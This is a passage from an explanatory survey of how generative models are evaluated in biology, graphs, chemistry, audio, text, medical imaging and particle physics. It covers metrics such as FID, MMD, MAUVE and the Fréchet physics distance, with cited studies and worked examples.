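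The gene-by-gene version misses how the activity of different genes is related. Suppose two genes are each active in half of the cells in both the real and generated sets. If every real cell has both genes active or neither, while every generated cell has exactly one active, then no generated cell resembles a real one. The average distance is still zero because each gene has the same distribution in both sets.

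Researchers also compute the distance in different spaces. Raw gene space uses every gene, so they can trace a difference to particular genes. But noisy genes with little biological relevance count as much as important ones, and with thousands of dimensions, all cells start to look about equally far apart.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which cells vary most and describes each cell by its position along the first 25, 50 or 100 of them. These positions are the features used to compare cells, as Inception's features are for images. PCA reduces noise, but it can lose a rare response that involves genes that vary little in untreated cells.

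A third option keeps only the differentially expressed genes, whose activity clearly differs between treated and untreated cells. This is closest to what biologists want to know, but researchers have to choose a threshold for a clear difference, and the selection can be unstable when there are few cells.

Rubbi and colleagues measured how much the choice of space matters. They took about 39,000 real cells covering 138 perturbations, generated 1,000 cells for each perturbation with one model, and scored the same data four ways. The energy distance in the table, which resembles MMD, compares the average distance between real and generated cells with the average distances within each set.

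| Space | Numbers per cell | Wasserstein-2 distance | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw genes | 2,000 | 104.3 | 0.65 |
| PCA | 100 | 53.8 | 0.20 |
| PCA | 50 | 33.6 | 0.09 |
| PCA | 25 | 17.2 | 0.09 |

The Wasserstein distance is six times as large in the first row as in the last. Some decrease is inevitable, because leaving out components can bring two cells closer together but never push them further apart. A model that scores 17.2 in one paper may therefore be worse than a model that scores 104.3 in another. A fixed factor would not convert scores between spaces, because going from 50 components to 25 halves the Wasserstein distance but leaves the energy distance at 0.09.

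The experiment used only one model, so it does not show whether the choice of space changes which model scores best. The table also has no row comparing two sets of real cells. Wasserstein estimates are very inaccurate in high dimensions, so sampling error could account for much of the 104.3.

### A toolkit for gene expression

Rubbi and colleagues released GGE, a Python toolkit that turns these hidden choices into explicit settings for the space, the number of PCA components, the rule for selecting genes and the Sinkhorn smoothing. The toolkit scores each combination of cell type and perturbation separately, then reports the mean and spread. Rubbi and colleagues recommend 50 PCA components for the main distance, selected genes for the biological response, and raw gene space only when researchers need to interpret individual genes.

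They also recommend preparing the data the same way for training and evaluation. Researchers usually correct for the total number of molecules detected in each cell and then take logarithms. Both steps change every distance, and papers rarely document them.

GGE also changes what a correlation measures. Most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so a model can match average expression levels closely and still get the response wrong. The invented example below illustrates this with four genes.

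| Average expression | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated cells | 10 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Real treated cells | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Generated treated cells | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The treatment raises gene 3 and lowers gene 4, and the model predicts the opposite, yet the correlation between the last two rows is 0.95. GGE instead correlates the changes from the untreated levels, which gives −1.

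The rule for selecting genes also affects this score. In a test by Rubbi and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.61 with the 20 most affected genes and 0.59 with the top 100. A strict threshold, which kept about 15 genes on average, lowered the correlation to 0.51. The spread was also much larger, at 0.22 compared with 0.07 for the top 20.

A toolkit with this many settings makes results reproducible, but two papers that use it can still choose different spaces. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, instead bundles scores and preparation steps into fixed profiles in its program cell-eval. Fixed profiles make papers easier to compare, but they make it harder to check whether a conclusion depends on the settings. Rubbi and colleagues compare only the designs of the two programs and have not tested them on the same models.

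### Graphs

The nodes of a graph, such as the people in a friendship network, have no natural order, and graphs differ in size, so evaluators usually summarise each graph as a histogram. The degree histogram shows how many nodes have each number of links. The clustering coefficient measures how many of a node's neighbours are linked to each other. The Laplacian spectrum uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. Every summary loses some information about the graph. For example, every clustering coefficient is 1 in a group of people who all know each other, and also in a network of several such groups with no contact between them.

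Researchers then compare the histograms with MMD, but the choice of kernel is a problem. O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, found that the papers introducing three popular models each used a different kernel. They ran all three models and rescored the output with each kernel and bandwidths from 0.00001 to 100,000. They labelled the models A, B and C to keep attention on the scoring.

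With degree histograms, changing the kernel at the same bandwidth changed which model ranked first. On another set of graphs, each of the three models ranked first under some choice of bandwidth and number of histogram bins. In a third test, Model B was clearly best at the bandwidths that separated the models most, but Model A ranked first at the bandwidth used in the original papers.

Extreme bandwidths help explain this, because they make almost all pairs of graphs look equally similar, so the ranking can depend on tiny differences. O'Bray and colleagues add that we can't tell from the values alone whether an MMD of 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ is meaningfully better than one of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

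One suggestion for graphs is to choose the kernel before looking at any model. Researchers take real graphs, add or remove more and more links at random, and keep the kernel and bandwidth whose maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rises most steadily with the damage. With the worst settings tested, MMD tended to fall as the damage increased. The suggestion also includes reporting the MMD between training and test graphs, to show what a very good result would look like.

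Even with a well-chosen kernel, MMD needs enough data. Krimmel and colleagues point out that common graph benchmarks have only 20 to 40 test graphs. At that size, the ordinary MMD estimate is mostly bias, and the unbiased one varies too much to compare models reliably. They released three larger datasets of 4,096 graphs each.

They then trained DiGress, a diffusion model, on one of these datasets, whose graphs consist of loosely connected communities, and checked whether each score improved during training. The share of structurally valid graphs had a rank correlation of 0.83 with training time. The correlation was 0.77 for PolyGraph Discrepancy, their classifier-based score from 0 to 1. For MMD, it was 0.68 when computed from clustering coefficients but only 0.11 when computed from degrees. This test assumes that more training improves the model, which the rising share of valid graphs supports.

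*PolyGraph Discrepancy* trains one classifier for each summary and reports the result for the summary that best separates real graphs from generated ones. This yields a single ranking without a kernel to tune, though researchers still have to choose which summaries to include. *Beyond MMD* (2025) also looks for a replacement and adds that MMD has difficulty judging a single graph because it compares whole sets.

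### Molecules

A molecule is a graph that has to obey the rules of chemistry. Many generators write it as a string of characters, with brackets for side branches and matching digits for rings. *Chemical Language Model Linker* (2024) gives an example of how a general text score can fail badly on these strings. A generated string that is missing only the final bracket is almost identical to the correct one as text, but it does not describe a possible molecule.

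Chemists use rule-based scores for generated molecules. Validity is the share of outputs that describe a possible molecule, uniqueness is the share left after removing duplicates, and novelty is the share absent from the training set. A model can score well on all three while generating molecules that are nothing like real drugs.

*Fréchet ChemNet Distance* (2018) proposed a version of FID for molecules that replaces Inception with ChemNet, a network trained to predict their biological activity. The metric applies the same Fréchet formula to the features from ChemNet's second-to-last layer. It should therefore respond to differences in chemical and biological properties as well as to a lack of variety.

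The rule-based scores are still necessary. *GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark for molecule generators, computes the Fréchet ChemNet Distance against the training set, so a model can score well by copying training molecules, as it can when FID is computed the same way. The benchmark's novelty score penalises copying, but a program that changed one atom in each training molecule might still do well on both scores.

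Krimmel and colleagues directly compare validity with a distance between distributions. They scored 10,000 molecules from each model with *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, replacing the graph histograms with chemical descriptions, such as the properties chemists use to judge whether a molecule could work as a drug.

| Dataset | Model | Valid molecules | PolyGraph Discrepancy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
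| GuacaMol | DiGress | 85.2% | 0.374 |
| GuacaMol | AutoGraph | 91.6% | 0.273 |
| GuacaMol | AutoGraph, pretrained on more molecules | 95.9% | 0.115 |
| MOSES | DiGress | 85.7% | 0.371 |
| MOSES | AutoGraph | 87.4% | 0.335 |

Both scores rank the models the same way. Pretraining raised AutoGraph's validity by only about four percentage points but cut the discrepancy by more than half, so validity alone would understate the improvement. Validity also becomes less useful for telling good models apart as it approaches 100%.

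The size of the generated library can change these scores even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model can produce 10,000 different molecules, all equally likely. In a library of 1,000, about 95% would be unique. In a library of 10,000, that falls to 63%, and in one of 100,000, to 10%. A paper that used a small library would therefore report a much higher uniqueness score for the same model.

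The Fréchet ChemNet Distance depends on library size too. *Chemical Language Model Linker* does not use it, citing the metric's high sensitivity to the number of molecules in both the paper's own early results and an independent evaluation. The metric was also sensitive to padding, the filler characters that make all strings the same length. Padding has no chemical meaning, so its effect resembles that of image resizing on FID.

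### Audio and text

Kilgour and others introduced the Fréchet Audio Distance in 2019 to evaluate programs that improve music recordings. It applies the Fréchet formula to features from VGGish, a network trained to classify sounds. The evaluator compares the recordings under test as a group with a separate collection of clean music, so they don't need matching clean versions. In the original experiments with artificial distortions, the distance correlated at 0.52 with human judgements, compared with 0.39 for the signal-to-distortion ratio, a standard audio measure. A correlation of 0.52 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the judgements unexplained.

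The later Kernel Audio Distance keeps the audio encoder but replaces the Fréchet formula with MMD, as KID does for images. This removes the bias in small samples, but the score still depends on the encoder. Training a network to tell a violin from a siren does little to make it sensitive to a slightly wrong note.

For text, Pillutla and others proposed MAUVE in 2021. A language model turns human and generated passages into vectors, and a clustering program sorts all the vectors into groups. P lists the share of human passages in each group, and Q lists the share of generated passages.

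MAUVE mixes the two lists, P and Q, in many proportions and measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each list from every mixture R. Comparing P and Q directly could give an infinite divergence, because some groups may contain only one kind of passage. Each mixture gives a point with coordinates exp(−c KL(Q || R)) and exp(−c KL(P || R)), where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

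Suppose the human passages split 50–50 between two groups and the generated passages split 90–10. An equal mixture of the two distributions splits 70–30. The divergence from this mixture is 0.116 for the generated passages and 0.087 for the human ones, so the point is at (0.56, 0.65). If the generator matched the human split, both coordinates would be 1.

The fixed range does not make MAUVE scores from different papers comparable, because the language model used as the encoder, the number of groups, the scaling constant and the passage length can all change the result. The encoder probably needs the most attention, since in the tests on text generators described earlier, four distances produced almost the same ranking until the encoder changed.

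### Brain scans

Medical scans are images, so researchers can apply FID and related metrics without changes. *Metrics that Matter* (Deo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores indicate that generated brain scans are useful for segmentation, in which a program outlines the blood vessels or the tumour in a scan. The usual measure of segmentation quality is the Dice score, which is 1 if the outline matches the correct one exactly and 0 if the two do not overlap.

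Generated scans have no correct outline, so Deo and colleagues trained a second network to predict the Dice score from a scan and its outline. They trained it on real scans whose correct outlines were known, then applied it to scans from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and a diffusion model.

| Model | Predicted Dice score, vessels | Predicted Dice score, tumours |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.86 | not tested |
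| GAN | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Diffusion model | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The GAN did better than the VAE on several distances for the vessel scans, but the scans it generated were much less suitable for segmentation. Choosing a model by distance alone could have led to the worse one for this task.

Deo and colleagues also altered real scans in known ways, which makes it easier to see what each kind of score misses.

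| Change to real scans | Distances such as FID and KID | Predicted Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour edges blurred, strongest setting | Almost no change | Fell from 0.948 to 0.845 |
| Noise typical of MRI scanners, strongest setting | Worsened | Fell from 0.907 to 0.451 |
| 45% of scans replaced with copies of training scans | Improved | 0.907 before, 0.909 after |
| Rarest of three artery patterns removed | Improved | 0.907 before, 0.904 after |

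The distances did not detect the blurred tumour edges, which could mislead a surgeon, and they improved when a model copied training scans or left out a rare anatomy. The segmentation score detected the blurring but not the other two faults, because the remaining scans were still easy to outline. Researchers who relied on only one kind of score would miss a serious fault.

These results come from two collections of brain scans and one kind of task. The Dice scores are predictions from a network trained on real scans, so they may be less accurate for generated ones. The test also measures how well an existing program handles generated scans, not how useful those scans would be for training a new program.

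Deo and colleagues kept Inception instead of using an encoder trained on medical images, citing research in which such encoders, including Med3D, gave less stable results. Even an encoder trained on data from the right field needs to be tested to show that it detects the relevant faults.

### Particle physics

Physicists at particle colliders study jets, narrow sprays of particles produced in collisions. They need enormous numbers of simulated jets, and generative models can produce them much faster than conventional simulation. In *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, Kansal, Li and colleagues (2022) tested which scores detect the errors such models typically make.

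One experiment began with points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and distorted the distribution in seven ways. The Fréchet distance was generally the most sensitive score when the mean or covariance changed. But it could not distinguish the original from two mixtures of Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance, because it compares only those two statistics. MMD detected both mixtures, but only with a fourth-order kernel, and KID uses a third-order one.

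The next test used simulated jets, each described by 36 quantities calculated from the energies and angles of its particles. The table shows how many standard errors separate the score for distorted jets from the score for undistorted ones. Values below about 2 could easily be due to chance. The last column is the AUROC of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

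| Distortion | Fréchet distance | MMD | Wasserstein distance | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet masses blurred | 580 | 30 | 6 | 0.52 |
| Most extreme jet masses removed | 66 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Particle momenta blurred | 64 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| Particle momenta shifted upwards | 830 | 360 | 4 | 0.99 |

The Fréchet distance has the weakest theoretical guarantee of the three distances and was by far the most sensitive to these distortions. The Wasserstein distance has a much stronger guarantee, but it is so slow to compute that Kansal and colleagues could use only small samples, which partly explains why it performed poorly. The classifier detected changes to individual particles but almost completely missed changes in how often different jet masses occurred.

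Kansal and colleagues named the Fréchet distance computed on physical quantities the Fréchet physics distance. They found that features from ParticleNet, a neural network that classifies jets, worked about as well, but they still prefer the physical quantities, which are easier to interpret and standardise.

The new Fréchet physics distance also separated two generators, MPGAN and GAPT, that older measures could not. On jet masses alone, MPGAN scored 0.54 and GAPT 0.56, a difference well within the margin of error. On the new distance, MPGAN scored 0.30, GAPT 0.66 and a separate set of real simulated jets 0.08 (all multiplied by 1,000). MPGAN is therefore more accurate, though still distinguishable from the real simulation. GAPT takes 9 microseconds per jet and MPGAN takes 41, so some users might accept GAPT's lower accuracy.

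*CaloChallenge 2022* (2024) extended this method across a field through a community challenge, in which research groups submitted generators that simulate how particles deposit energy in a detector. The organisers computed the Fréchet physics distance and its MMD counterpart for the submissions, using at least 10,000 samples for the Fréchet distance. They also calculated baseline scores and errors for each dataset, so readers could see how close a submission came to the best achievable result.

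### What can different fields share?

The procedure works in every field with enough real data. Researchers can hold back some real samples and report their distance from the reference set, whether the samples are cells, graphs or particle jets. They can also fix the number of samples and repeat the calculation to measure how much the result varies.

Testing a score on data with known damage before using it to rank models is just as widely applicable. O'Bray, Deo, Kansal and their colleagues all did this, and each test exposed failures that would not have been visible in a table of model scores. However, the damage has to be typical of the field; random noise, for example, would not have revealed that FID overlooks blurred tumour edges.

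Reporting rules can also be the same for every type of data, provided that papers give each metric's formula and settings along with its name. For example, Deo and colleagues describe FD∞ as the largest divergence along any projection and cite Chong and Forsyth, who instead defined it as the Fréchet distance that an unlimited number of samples would give. A reader who knew only the name could not tell which quantity a paper had computed.

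Features are much harder to standardise. In *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues (2022) made the most ambitious attempt, looking for a single encoder that would work for all graphs. ChemNet accepts only molecule strings, and a graph network trained on one dataset may not accept the node labels of another, so they used an untrained graph network with random weights. When they gradually rewired the links in grid-shaped graphs, its features separated the rewired graphs from the originals about as well as a trained network's did, and they concluded that pretraining is unnecessary.

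This works as a default for graphs without an established set of features, but later results suggest that it should not be used alone. In the DiGress experiment by Krimmel and colleagues, MMD on features from the same type of network had a correlation of −0.25 with training time, so it tended to worsen as the model improved. They also found that no single description of a graph was best for every dataset and every kind of damage. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* therefore keeps the classifier and formula the same but lets each field use its own descriptions, as it did for molecules.

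Each field needs its own validity rules because they contain knowledge that general features may lack. Removing a bracket from the string that represents a molecule barely changes the string but makes the molecule impossible, and only a program that knows the notation can reliably catch the error. Each field also has to decide which omissions are unacceptable. For example, a model may score better on a general distance by leaving out a rare artery pattern.

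Some subjects have too few real images for even the shared procedure. Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, generated satellite pictures of nuclear power plants, of which only about 400 exist. They ruled out FID because they had only 202 usable real images, far fewer than Inception's 2,048 features, and had already used them to train the models. They kept the Inception Score as their only automatic measure, since it needs no real images, but it had a strong negative correlation with human ratings. This left the more than 30,000 ratings they collected from people as the only usable evidence of quality.
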